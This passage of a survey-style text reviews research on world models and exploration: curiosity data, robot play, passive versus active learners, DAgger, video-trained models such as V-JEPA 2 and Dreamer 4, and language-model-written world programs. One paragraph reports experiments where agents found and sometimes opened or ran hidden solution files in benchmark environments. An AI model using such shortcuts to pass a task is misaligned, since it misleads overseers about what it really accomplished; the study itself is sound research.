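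Random data greatly improved predictions but lowered the planning score, possibly because the planner starts its search from actions suggested by a policy trained to imitate recorded actions, and random actions are poor ones to imitate. If so, expert data may have raised the score partly by giving the planner a better start. The scores are also noisy, because each comes from only three episodes per task. On ten tasks that the model already knew, the score was 0.316 with data from a collector that never moved and 0.308 with the combined data.

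In the combined test, data from human play gave better predictions than data from curiosity, by 0.89 decibels. But half of the test clips came from human play, and on those clips even random data did better than curiosity data. On the expert clips, curiosity data did better than human play data. Hansen and Wang note that the data most like the test gave the best results. The combined figure therefore doesn't show that people are better at collecting the data a world model needs.

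Human play had one advantage on both sets of clips, which was that the model trained on it relied more on the actions than the model trained on curiosity did. Shuffling the actions multiplied its prediction error by 1.90 on expert clips and 2.93 on human-play clips, compared with 1.75 and 2.24 for the curiosity-trained model. People playing an unfamiliar game already suspect that balls bounce and walls block the way, so they can try things that are likely to have an effect. The curious collector had to plan with the original model, whose predictions for these tasks were far worse than repeating the last image. The warning sign it pursued also measures how unfamiliar a predicted image looks, not how much the agent would learn from the action.

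Much of the improvement in prediction came from learning what the new scenes looked like and had little to do with actions. When Hansen and Wang trained only the dynamics model on the random data, predictions stayed at −11.3 decibels, but when they also trained the tokenizer, the figure rose to +2.7. Even data from a collector that never moved could help the model learn how the scenes looked. A better test of curiosity would start with a tokenizer that could already reconstruct them.

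### Hours of robot play

It is hard to leave a robot hand to pursue novelty by itself, because it can drop the object it is exploring or damage itself. *PlayPolicy* (He, Dou and colleagues, 2026) starts with human play. An operator wearing a glove controlled a hand with 22 joints, turning a cube about without any goal, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate this play. The policy then played by itself for hours, and the researchers trained a world model on the resulting data.

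As the robot's recorded play grew from 0.54 to 5.11 hours, the average error in predicting the cube's orientation 50 steps ahead fell from 34.96° to 28.40°. Most of the improvement came in the first two hours. Assuming that the cube would not turn gave an error of 38.60°, so even the best model reduced the error by only about a quarter.

A fixed policy that keeps repeating the movements it knows would produce diminishing returns like these. The policy imitates human play whether or not the world model has already learned what those movements do, so another hour of data may contain little that is new. A collector that looked for gaps in the model might keep improving it for longer, but it might also spend its time dropping the cube. He and colleagues argue that novelty rewards do not produce the sustained contact needed to handle an object, but they have not yet reported results from their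 planned comparison with curiosity.

They did compare two play policies that imitated the operator about equally well. The policy that always gave the same response to a situation covered 88% of the cube's possible orientations but only 55% of the transitions between them. The one that sampled from a range of responses covered 99% of the orientations and 84% of the transitions. A robot can therefore visit most states and still miss many of the transitions between them, which a world model has to predict.

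### How well language models explore

Language models have read about so many situations that they seldom face one with no relevant knowledge, but this can lead them to act on a first guess without checking it. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a limited number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate hills and one tall, narrow peak. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 85% of the maximum on average, while a program of a few lines reached 94% by spreading out most of its queries and then searching around the best point. In a branching tree where the most promising early paths led to poor rewards, the figures were 58% and 94%. The models did better when the researchers divided the same number of queries among several independent runs, although a perfect searcher could gain nothing from this.

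Models vary greatly in how well they explore. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put models in three text environments with no task, told them to explore for up to 100 steps, and measured their coverage, the share of important places, objects and possible actions they discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5%, GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and three small open models found between 22% and 31%. The researchers then gave each model's notes to the same small model to use in carrying out tasks. Notes from Opus raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points, but its own notes lowered it by 2.2, so a few scattered observations can apparently be worse than none. Training the small model on task rewards reduced its coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. Alternating task training with rewards for coverage improved its task success, even when it had no separate time to explore.

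These models had instructions to explore. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow up useful information they come across while working. They hid complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In 97.5% of attempts at one benchmark, the open model gpt-oss-120b read documentation for a command that would display the solution, but it used the command in only 0.5%. In a benchmark of command-line tasks, three models found the solution file about 80% of the time and opened or ran it in 37–50% of attempts. More reasoning raised the rate at which gpt-oss-120b opened or ran the file from 11% to 37%, while adding a file-editing tool lowered its rate of using the solution in software tasks. Engländer and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of curiosity. However, training that discourages cheating could also make a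 model avoid a file labelled as the solution, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem.

People seem to explore without a specific hypothesis more often than language models do. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games that come without rules or stated goals. They compared successful games by people and by language models. In both groups, about 49% of the actions intended to gain information tested a specific hypothesis. Exploring something unfamiliar without a hypothesis accounted for 40.6% of such actions among people and 10.7% among the models. The real difference may be smaller, because 35.5% of the models' actions fell into a mixed category that was rare among people.

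Exploring without a hypothesis can be sensible, because information gain depends on which rules the agent considers possible. If the true rule is not among them, the calculation assigns no value to discovering it. *OPINE-World* (2026), a system for the same games, therefore revises its account of which objects and properties matter, as well as looking for actions that would tell competing explanations apart.

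The software around a language model can greatly affect how well it plays an unfamiliar game. *Twin* (2026) reports that a leading model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when it played directly and 61.1% when it worked through a standard coding tool. When it also wrote a world model of each game as a program and checked that program against what happened, it scored 93.3%. Every move tests the program. But a program that has correctly predicted the result of every move so far may still not show how to win, so the agent has to keep exploring to find the goal.

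## Why a learner can fail on data that worked for another

In experiments, an agent often fails to learn a task from the same records that another agent learned it from, even when both have the same kind of network. The second agent makes its own mistakes, which take it into situations that the first agent seldom recorded.

### How mistakes compound

The simplest case is imitation by *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. Suppose a driving policy trained this way turns slightly late on a bend. The car is now closer to the verge than the expert ever drove, so the policy has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further from the expert's path. This is *compounding error*, a distribution shift caused by the learner's own actions.

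Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classic bounds. Let T be the number of steps in a task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

T²ε

The square arises because there are T chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps. Now suppose that the policy errs with probability ε in the situations that it visits *itself*, and that a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The excess is then at most

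uTε

With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the limit is 10 without correction and 0.1 with it. If the task is twice as long, the limits are 40 and 0.2. These are worst cases, and even if the first mistake ruined every step from then on, the average total loss over 100 steps would be about 4.9. The limit with correction is useful only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. When a mistake sends a car over a cliff, u may be as large as T, which makes the two limits equal.

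To reach the second bound, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

In a racing game with a track that floats in space, a controller trained on a person's laps kept falling off however many laps it trained on, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from some way off, so the demonstrations never showed a player standing right next to one. DAgger is still in use, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution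 in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard method.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that a learner trained only on demonstrations can keep the gap between its performance and the expert's proportional to the run length T, rather than T². Their proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner's network can represent the expert exactly, and that training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the expert's action. Under these assumptions, more demonstrations reduce the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run, whatever its length. Without further assumptions, asking the expert for corrections can't improve on this guarantee.

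Robots are a harder case because their actions vary continuously, and no learner can match the demonstrated actions exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic policy can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. In their simulation of such a system, sending no commands at all eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies. Demonstrations that are spread widely enough avoid the problem.

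Correction also helps when the learner is too simple to copy the expert. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a learner that can consult the expert in situations the learner itself reaches only needs to represent how good each action is, which can be much easier than representing exactly what the expert would do. They also proved that no method can do this in general from recordings alone.

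These results are about policies, but similar limits apply to world models. The guarantees in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) compare an agent only with policies that encounter situations and take actions close to those in the model's training data. But a world model is easier to correct in one respect, because the environment supplies the right outcome whenever the agent acts, while DAgger needs an expert who knows the right action.

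### Two agents, one stream of data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Held and Hein's kitten carousel experiment for artificial agents. An active agent played an Atari game and learned from its own play. A passive agent, the yoked control, trained on the same batches of data in the same order. The two agents' networks differed only in their random starting weights. Unlike the kitten in the basket, the passive agent received a record of every action the active agent took.

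These agents' networks estimate Q(s, a), the total reward expected after taking action a in situation s, and the agents nearly always take the action with the highest estimate. They have no separate world model. Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn what the active agents had learned from the same data. After 100 million steps, the two agents in a pair preferred different actions in an average of more than 75% of recorded situations.

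The drawer with the catch shows how this can happen. Suppose that lifting the handle before pulling is worth 10 points and pulling straight is worth 2. If the active agent starts with an estimate of 12 for the straight pull, it tries one, the drawer stays shut, and the estimate falls. If it starts with an estimate of 1 instead, it will rarely pull straight, so its data will contain few straight pulls. A passive agent that starts at 12 and learns from this data then has little to correct its estimate, and when it gets to act, it pulls straight. The active agent easily corrects its own overestimates by acting on them, but it doesn't act on the passive agent's overestimates, so its data may not correct them.

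Different starting points do not fully explain the failure. In a variant called the *forked tandem*, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent, made an exact copy of it, and stopped training the original. The original kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy therefore began as a skilled player, with data from a policy identical to its initial one, yet its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

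Ostrovski and colleagues then tested three possible causes separately. One was *bootstrapping*, in which an agent updates its estimate from another estimate instead of waiting to see the final score. In simplified form, the update is

Q(s, a) ← r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An overestimate on the right-hand side spreads to the left. To break this cycle, the researchers had the passive agent use the active agent's estimates on the right. This stopped the passive agent from overestimating relative to the active one, but its scores improved only a little. They also ran a forked tandem without bootstrapping, in which the copy simply learned to predict the rewards that followed each recorded action. Its predictions for those actions became more accurate, and its play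 still collapsed, because it misjudged the actions that the data rarely contained.

The data distribution mattered more. Passive agents did better relative to their active partners when those partners took random actions more often. Randomness in the game itself made little difference, presumably because it adds no new choices to the data. Giving the passive agent a larger store of past play mostly delayed its decline, and training it more often on the same data made it perform worse.

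The remaining possible cause was *function approximation*. A network generalises, so an update for one situation also changes its estimates for others. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) later reported that a single update on 32 recorded steps changes the preferred action in a significant proportion of all situations. Unlike a passive agent, an active agent soon finds out which of these changes were bad. Ostrovski and colleagues reduced the scope for bad changes by having the passive agent share layers of the active agent's network. When the passive agent trained only the last of the five layers itself, it did as well as the active agent. In another test, the passive agent learned to copy the active agent's estimates for every action, including those not taken. This greatly reduced the gap between the two agents, and closed it in some games.

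Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that the failure comes from the combination of limited data and a network that generalises from it wrongly, and that bootstrapping amplifies it. This also explains why the Bayesian argument that a watcher should lose nothing does not apply to these agents. A Bayesian learner that had seen few straight pulls would remain uncertain about them, but the network produces only a single value estimate for each action. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick the one whose value is most overestimated.

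### A policy that trains inside its world model

One might hope that world models would avoid this problem, since a drawer works the same way whoever opens it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested this with DreamerV3, an agent that trains a world model on recorded data and then trains its policy entirely on the model's imagined rollouts. They used 31 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects with a robot arm and simple arcade games. Nine of the tasks appear twice, once with camera images as input and once with measurements of the body's position. They compared three agents:

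| Agent | Training data |
|---|---|
| Active | Its own experience, gathered as it trained |
| Tandem | The same batches as the active agent, in the same order |
| Passive | Everything the active agent ever gathered, available from the start |

The passive agent sometimes learned faster at first, because its data included successful runs from the beginning. But both offline agents often ended up well below the active agent, and the tandem agent usually did worst.

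Three agents had to move a ball from the top left of a small maze to the bottom right, and only the active agent succeeded. Chen and colleagues counted how often each place on each agent's final path appeared in the training data. The median count was 650 for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. All three had trained on data from the same run, but the two offline agents went into parts of the maze that this data hardly covered.

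Chen and colleagues explain this with a loop that only the active agent can break:

1. The world model wrongly predicts a high reward in some region that the data hardly cover.
2. The policy, which trains only in imagination, learns to go there.
3. An active agent really goes there, finds no reward and adds the result to its data. The model improves, and the policy stops making the detour.
4. An offline agent gets no such result. The error remains in the model, and the policy goes on training on it.
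5. When the offline agent is finally tested, it heads into the unfamiliar region. There the model also misjudges the agent's current situation. Since the policy acts on that judgement, its next action may take it further still from anything it knows.

The survey *World Models* (2026) calls it *model exploitation* when a policy finds high rewards that exist only because the model is inaccurate. In the maze, the passive agent's model at one point produced an image of the ball near the goal when the ball was still far away. On other tasks too, the offline agents consistently predicted high rewards for runs that earned little.

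The loop involves both a world model and a policy, and either could cause the failure. To separate their effects, Chen and colleagues gave the tandem agent a copy of the active agent's world model at every step of training, so that only the policies differed. This almost closed the gap in a hopping task, but a large gap remained in a task where a four-legged robot has to run.

They also trained a new policy in the active agent's finished world model, which was now fixed, but this brought no such benefit. The model had been good enough for the policy trained alongside it, but it probably still had errors that a new policy could find, and these were no longer being corrected.

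An offline agent can fail even if its world model is perfect. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model in several established methods with the true rules of the simulation, and on most tasks the methods then failed completely. These methods imagine only a few steps at a time, starting from recorded situations, and the agent can reach some situations only on the last step. It uses its estimate of such a situation's value but never imagines acting from there, so nothing corrects the estimate. These methods differ from DreamerV3, but the result is a reason not to assume that the world model is at fault whenever an offline agent does badly.

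### Which data suited the passive agents

Chen and colleagues next split the active agent's experience into an early half and a late half, and treated the late half as expert data because it consisted mainly of successful runs. Passive agents trained on this half did even worse than those trained on the full set. A mixture drawn from the full set, equal in size to each half, generally gave better results than either half alone.

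The maze was an exception because the early half worked better there than the mixture. The active agent had already solved the maze by the midpoint, so its later runs were nearly all the same, and including them left less room for varied ones. This fits Bateman and colleagues' finding that skilled behaviour contains little information about actions the expert avoids.

Passive agents did much better on exploration data. The active agent collected this data using Plan2Explore's reward, which favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts with low confidence, and also trained a separate policy for the task. Passive agents trained on the same data generally did better at the task than that policy. On some tasks, they matched an active agent that had pursued the task from the start. So an agent can learn well from another agent's experience if the data cover enough of the situations the learner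 might end up in.

Pure exploration did not work for everything. On two hard tasks, four-legged running and picking up and placing an object, agents trained on it scored much lower than agents trained on task data, since many of the exploratory runs had nothing to do with the task. The researchers therefore tried a mixed reward for the collecting agent:

r = (1 − w) × task reward + w × exploration reward

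Of the weights tested, 0.5 worked best for four-legged running, and 0.9 worked best for the maze and for picking and placing. Someone collecting a dataset for other agents would therefore have to guess the right mixture in advance or include data from several mixtures.

### Every model took a different test

Chen and colleagues also measured how well each world model predicted, and the offline agents' models usually did much worse than the active agent's. But they scored each model on rollouts of its own agent's policy. Because the models were tested on different data, the gap does not show that an agent's own experience gives it a better world model.

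To see why this matters, take two *identical* models whose average error is 1 in familiar places and 10 in unfamiliar ones. One belongs to an agent that spends 98% of its time in familiar places, and the other to an agent that spends half its time there. Their scores are

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5

The second model appears to be more than four times worse, but the whole difference comes from where the agents went. The tandem agent may be close to this case, because its model trained on the same batches as the active agent's. Chen and colleagues say one would expect two such models to perform equally well, and they attribute the difference to where their agents go.

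A passive agent can also play badly when its model's error is low. This happened with one agent in the arcade game Freeway, where the player has to cross a road full of fast cars. Being hit ends the attempt and returns the player to the start, where the model is accurate, so the agent never stayed in unfamiliar situations for long.

A fairer test would pool rollouts from all the agents and score every model on the whole pool, though the result would still depend on which rollouts were included. In the block-pushing task, Bateman and colleagues found that the best source of training data depended on which policy produced the test rollouts.

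Several of Chen and colleagues' results do not depend on the prediction scores. The task scores are comparable across agents because the environment awards them by the same rules. These scores alone show that offline agents often do worse than the agent whose data they share, that expert data alone makes this problem worse, and that exploration data can largely remove it. The objection also does not apply to the experiment with the copied world model, because both agents used the same model and any remaining gap must have come from their policies.

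The prediction scores support only the claim that an active agent's model is accurate in the places where that agent goes, which is what the agent needs. It is unknown whether it is also the more accurate model elsewhere. Experiments that used the same test for every model, such as Yin and colleagues' comparison of robot play with human demonstrations, provide stronger evidence that varied data improves the model itself.

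### Small doses of the learner's own data

If the problem lies in the situations the learner's own policy leads it to, some direct experience of those situations should help. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by letting both agents play and mixing their data. When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank considerably, and at 50% it disappeared.

Chen and colleagues found much the same with world models. Their passive agent started with all the active agent's data and added 2,000 steps of its own at regular intervals. When these additions totaled 10% of the original data, the passive agent generally caught up with the active one. At 1%, training became unstable, and on some tasks the agent did worse than with no data of its own. Chen and colleagues suggest that its performance rose after each addition, then declined as the model again fit the fixed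 data too closely.

They also let the agent decide when it needed more data. Every 5,000 steps, it compared its model's error on new rollouts with the error on stored ones, and collected another 2,000 steps if the ratio was above 1.35. Testing the model on the agent's own rollouts makes sense because the agent only needs to know whether the model is reliable where it is going. On average, the agent added 5.67% and did about as well as with a fixed 10%. The amount ranged from nothing on two tasks to 20% on a reaching task with camera images.

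The agent needed more interaction with the environment than the figure of 5.67% suggests, because that figure leaves out the rollouts used for the check. Four episodes every 5,000 steps come to 800 episodes over a million steps. At 500 steps per episode, as in the maze, that is 400,000 steps in the environment, several times the amount that the agent added to its data. Chen and colleagues point out that checking less often would reduce this number. The agent could also have trained on those rollouts.

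Neither group of researchers compared the learner's own data with an equal amount of new data from a third agent, so some of the benefit may have come from more varied data, whoever collected it. If either group's explanation is right, the learner's own data should help more, because it is most likely to contain the learner's own mistakes, but this still needs a direct test.

A learner's own data doesn't always help either. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) adapted DAgger to world models. Their planner starts with a random series of actions, uses the model to calculate how a small change to each action would affect the predicted distance to the goal, and adjusts the actions step by step. The researchers ran the resulting plans in a simulator to find their actual outcomes, then trained the model on those outcomes.

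They compared this with *adversarial training*, which requires no new experience. It makes the small changes to recorded situations and actions that most increase the model's error, then trains the model to still predict the recorded outcome. They also tried the original model with a different planner, which samples many action sequences and concentrates on the most promising. The table shows how often each combination reached the goal.

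| Task | Original model | Trained on its planner's own plans | Adversarial training | Original model, sampling planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Getting past a wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Training on the planner's own plans helped only in the maze. In the block-pushing task, the original model was good enough for the sampling planner to succeed 92% of the time. The step-by-step planner did worse with the same model because small irregularities in the predictions led it to plans that worked only in the model's predictions. Adversarial training, unlike new data, smoothed out those irregularities. Trying a different planner on the same model is an easy way to check whether more data is likely to help.

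## How far observed text and video can go

Agents often fail to learn from another agent's records, but several of the most capable world models have learned mostly or entirely from events they did not cause. Their developers think that a machine should learn mostly by observation, and that it then needs only a little interaction to apply what it has learned.

### The case for observation

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that machines should learn to understand the world, and to act in it, largely by observation. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with a system that LeCun helped develop, trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Records of robots' actions are much scarcer. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 public robot datasets, which together held 6,692 hours of recorded actions, about 1/150 of the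 hours of video used in *V-JEPA 2*.

Recordings also cover events that nobody would want a robot to learn about by trial and error, such as floods, fires and crashes. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) points out that a partly trained robot can do damage. According to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, the researchers behind Genie, Google DeepMind's generator of interactive video, mainly have robotics and disaster simulation in mind as uses for it.

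Text and video also record what people have discovered. The footage available to Assran and colleagues included about 134,000 hours of YouTube tutorials, in which someone who already knows how to do a job shows the steps. The viewer doesn't have to repeat the failed attempts that came before.

### How video can teach what actions do

Video without action labels can teach a model only p(s′ | s), while an agent needs p(s′ | s, a). The form of Bayes' rule behind the mutual-information bound connects the two:

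p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s) × q(a | s, s′) / π(a | s)

As before, π describes how often people take the action, and q infers the action from what came before and after. The first factor covers how drawers slide, cloth folds and water pours, and learning it takes a lot of data but no labels. The second factor, q, is often easy to learn. In a video game, for example, two consecutive frames usually show which key the player pressed, so a small labelled set may be enough to learn q.

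In the drawer example, people lifted the handle in 95 of 100 attempts and pulled straight in the other 5. Video alone gives a 0.95 chance of opening. If labelled attempts show that every opening followed a lift, the formula gives a chance of 0.95 × 1 / 0.95 = 1 after a lift and 0.95 × 0 / 0.05 = 0 after a straight pull. If nobody ever pulls straight, the second calculation becomes 0/0, and no amount of video can show whether a straight pull would open the drawer. The formula also assumes that the people in the videos behave like those in the labelled set.

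OpenAI trained its Minecraft agent VPT to imitate play in YouTube videos. It first trained a network on labelled play to recognise players' actions, then used that network to label 270,000 hours of video.

A model can also learn from unlabelled video by inventing its own labels. One network receives two consecutive frames and picks one of, for example, eight codes. A second network receives only the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. Each code carries at most 3 bits, far too little to describe an image, so training favours codes for what is hardest to predict from the first frame. In a platform game, that is often whether the character runs left, runs right or jumps. These codes are called *latent actions*, and a player can later choose them to control the generated video. Google DeepMind's first Genie model worked this way. It learned interactive environments from unlabelled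 video in 2024, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026).

The first network's input includes the outcome, so a code may stand for an outcome instead of an action. In the drawer videos, one code could mean "slides out" and another "stays shut". The model's predictions would be excellent, but nothing would link the codes to the movements of a robot's gripper. Codes can also stand for camera movements or passers-by. To use such a model, a robot needs some labelled examples that connect the codes to its motor commands.

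### A hundred hours of labels in Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues measured how much action data a world model needs. Their agent, Dreamer 4, has a world model trained on 2,541 hours of Minecraft played by contractors. For this test, they used all the video but withheld most of the keyboard and mouse actions. The model then had to predict 16 steps of unseen recordings, given the players' real actions.

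The table reports image similarity using PSNR, which compares pixels, and SSIM, which compares visual structure. Both are scaled so that 0% is the score of a model trained without actions and 100% is the score of a model trained with all of them.

| Actions available in training | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Only for the Overworld, tested in the Nether and End | 76% | 80% |

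One hundred hours is about 4% of the total. The last row is more surprising because the model predicted the effects of actions fairly well in the Nether and the End, which it had seen only in unlabelled video. The Nether is full of lava and the End has black towers, while the Overworld has forests and oceans.

This is good evidence that a model can learn most of its dynamics without labels, but the conditions were favourable. The unlabelled video showed the same game as the labelled video, with the same controls and view. The difference between web video of people's hands and a robot's own camera view and movements is much larger. The test also replayed what players did, so it gives little evidence about actions that players avoid.

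In a more demanding test, a person tried to carry out 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, by playing inside each world model. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and five in Oasis, the best earlier model tested. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures the player had not built. It apparently predicted what players usually do next, regardless of what this player did.

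Hafner and colleagues also trained a policy inside the world model. It obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long games and a diamond in 0.7%, and was the first agent to find diamonds without interacting with the game during training. But this version had action labels for all 2,541 hours, so the result doesn't show what an agent could do with labels for only 100. The agent's predecessor used no human data but needed a lot of experience from its own play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps of play.

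### From internet video to a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 learned in two stages. In the first, it predicted abstract features of the missing parts of videos instead of their pixels, which let it ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. Assran and colleagues then froze this network and trained a smaller one to predict the next frame's features from the current features, the position of a robot arm and its next movement. The second stage used less than 62 hours of recordings, in which people steered an arm by remote control and sometimes failed.

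The robot receives a photograph of the goal. It samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, and refines the most promising ones ten times. Then it makes the best movement and looks again. In one example, the correct movement was 10 cm and the model's highest-rated movement was about 5 cm, an error the robot can correct on its next move.

The researchers tested it on robot arms in two labs that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained on over a million robot trajectories and then on the full dataset that the 62 hours came from. Each figure below is an average over 20 attempts.

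| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 did better than Octo with far less robot data. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the video, because Octo imitates actions while V-JEPA 2 plans them. The researchers also helped V-JEPA 2 by trying several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well and, in the pick-and-place tasks, by giving the robot two intermediate photographs as well as the final one.

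RoboJEPA, the October 2026 successor to V-JEPA 2, still relies on a frozen network from the V-JEPA family but used more than 100 times as much action data. Given a single goal photograph, the largest version grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted it in 50%, and picked it up and placed it in 27%. The pick-and-place figure is not comparable with V-JEPA 2's, because only V-JEPA 2 was also given intermediate photographs.

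Zholus and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that, in simulation, the ability to predict how a robot's actions affect other objects appeared last. Moving the arm to a given position took about 10²⁰ computing operations of training. Moving it while holding an object took three times as many, and steering it round an obstacle took about ten times as many. Pushing an object took about 100 times as many, even though the researchers counted any movement towards the target as a success. In the pushing task the arm starts and finishes in the same pose, so a plan can only match the goal photograph if the model predicts that the push will move the object.

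### Looking real and responding correctly

*World-in-World* found that good-looking video does not guarantee success. Assran and colleagues also tested Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of footage, 20 times as much as V-JEPA 2. They first trained it further on the same robot dataset. Cosmos moved the arm to a target in 80% of attempts but never successfully picked up and placed an object. Part of the reason may be that it could evaluate only 80 movements at a time, which still took four minutes per action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. But the extra video clearly did not make up for the difference.

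Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, its current interactive video model, in October 2026. The model generates a scene with sound from a user's description, and the user can move through it, change the weather or add characters while it runs. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes it as the company's most realistic and interactive world model. The stated limitations include objects that change or drift, trouble with several characters interacting, and a limit of about one minute of continuous use. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of someone who turns a corner in a castle and comes back to find an extra tower.

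In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a researcher gives this test of success: "When the model is doing a good job, it looks realistic." That is a sensible test for film-making, but robotics also requires the picture to change correctly when the command changes. Google DeepMind's robotics demonstration doesn't address this. In it, a language model plans a task and passes each step to Genie 4 as a caption. A caption such as "pick up the cup" already describes the result, so a video that follows it will show the cup being picked up, whether or not any particular motor command would have worked. The approach may still be useful for producing varied scenes in which to test robots.

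The actions a model accepts also limit what researchers can test. Hafner and colleagues could not include the earlier Genie 3 in their Minecraft comparison because it accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button.

### What a language model knows before it acts

The text that a language model trains on is observed data too. Che and colleagues' language agent, for example, predicted nearly half of its observations correctly before any training on the household tasks. In Minecraft, Hafner and colleagues found that an imitation policy did better when it started from Gemma 3, a general model of text and images, than from scratch, and better still when it started from a world model trained on video of the game.

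Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, tested how far such knowledge can replace interaction. Their method, Pinductor, has a language model write a world model as a program:

1. The language model receives a description of the task, ten demonstrations, and a list of the variables that make up a state. It writes rules for how the state changes and what the agent will see.
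2. The method runs the program on the demonstrations and compares the predicted observations with the real ones.
3. The language model receives the worst mismatches and revises the program, over several rounds.
4. The agent plans with the best program for three episodes, adding each one to the data for further revision.

Most of the tasks were small grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. DreamerV3, the comparison in the last column, had the same ten demonstrations plus 1,000 episodes of its own.

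| Task | Program from one attempt | Full Pinductor | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 14% won | 83% | 97% |
| Lava | 8% | 83% | 39% |
| Four rooms | 5% | 80% | 91% |
| Unlock | 11% | 53% | 87% |
| Block | 49% | 60% | 75% |

Pinductor used about 330 times less interaction than DreamerV3, and did much better on one task and somewhat worse on the others. The first column shows that the language model's first guess was seldom enough to win, although it often had the rules right. When Six and colleagues checked the programs in every possible situation, 40 of 49 first attempts at Four rooms matched the true rules exactly, but only 5 of 50 did for Lava. The check did not cover a program's assumptions about how a game starts, which may be one reason the Four rooms programs still won so rarely.

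Some of this knowledge may be memory of these particular games, since the grid worlds come from MiniGrid, a public benchmark. When the researchers replaced the object names with uninformative labels, the language model still mentioned MiniGrid in 48 of 50 runs, though its agents scored lower. Without any description of the task, the average score fell from 0.433 to 0.130 on Four rooms and from 0.594 to zero on Lava. The demonstrations alone evidently did not contain enough information for the language model to work out what lava does.

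### The move that nobody demonstrated

Block is different because Six and colleagues wrote the game themselves, so its particular rules were not in any training text. A gripper moves along a row of stacks and rearranges the blocks. If it tries to move past the end of the row, it stays where it is. None of the 780 demonstration steps included such a move, so a program in which the gripper reappears at the other end fitted the data just as well as one with the correct rule.

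Eight of the ten runs had the correct rule after revision on the demonstrations. The data could not have taught the rule, so it presumably came from the language model's expectations, which were a better guide than chance. The other two runs had the wrong rule and kept it through all three episodes. In three of the eight runs that had the correct rule, revisions after the agent began to play replaced it with the wrong one, and only one of these runs recovered.

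Agents with a correct program solved 95% of their games, while those with the wrong rule scored zero in all 11 of theirs. They kept trying to use a shortcut that did not exist, and 38% of their actions changed nothing, compared with 6% for the others. But a wrong belief about an action does no harm as long as it never makes that action look like the best choice. On Lava, half the runs also had an incorrect program, but they scored nearly as well as the rest, 0.457 against 0.514. Stepping into lava ends the episode in the real game, while the incorrect programs treated lava as impossible to enter, so the agent avoided it either way.

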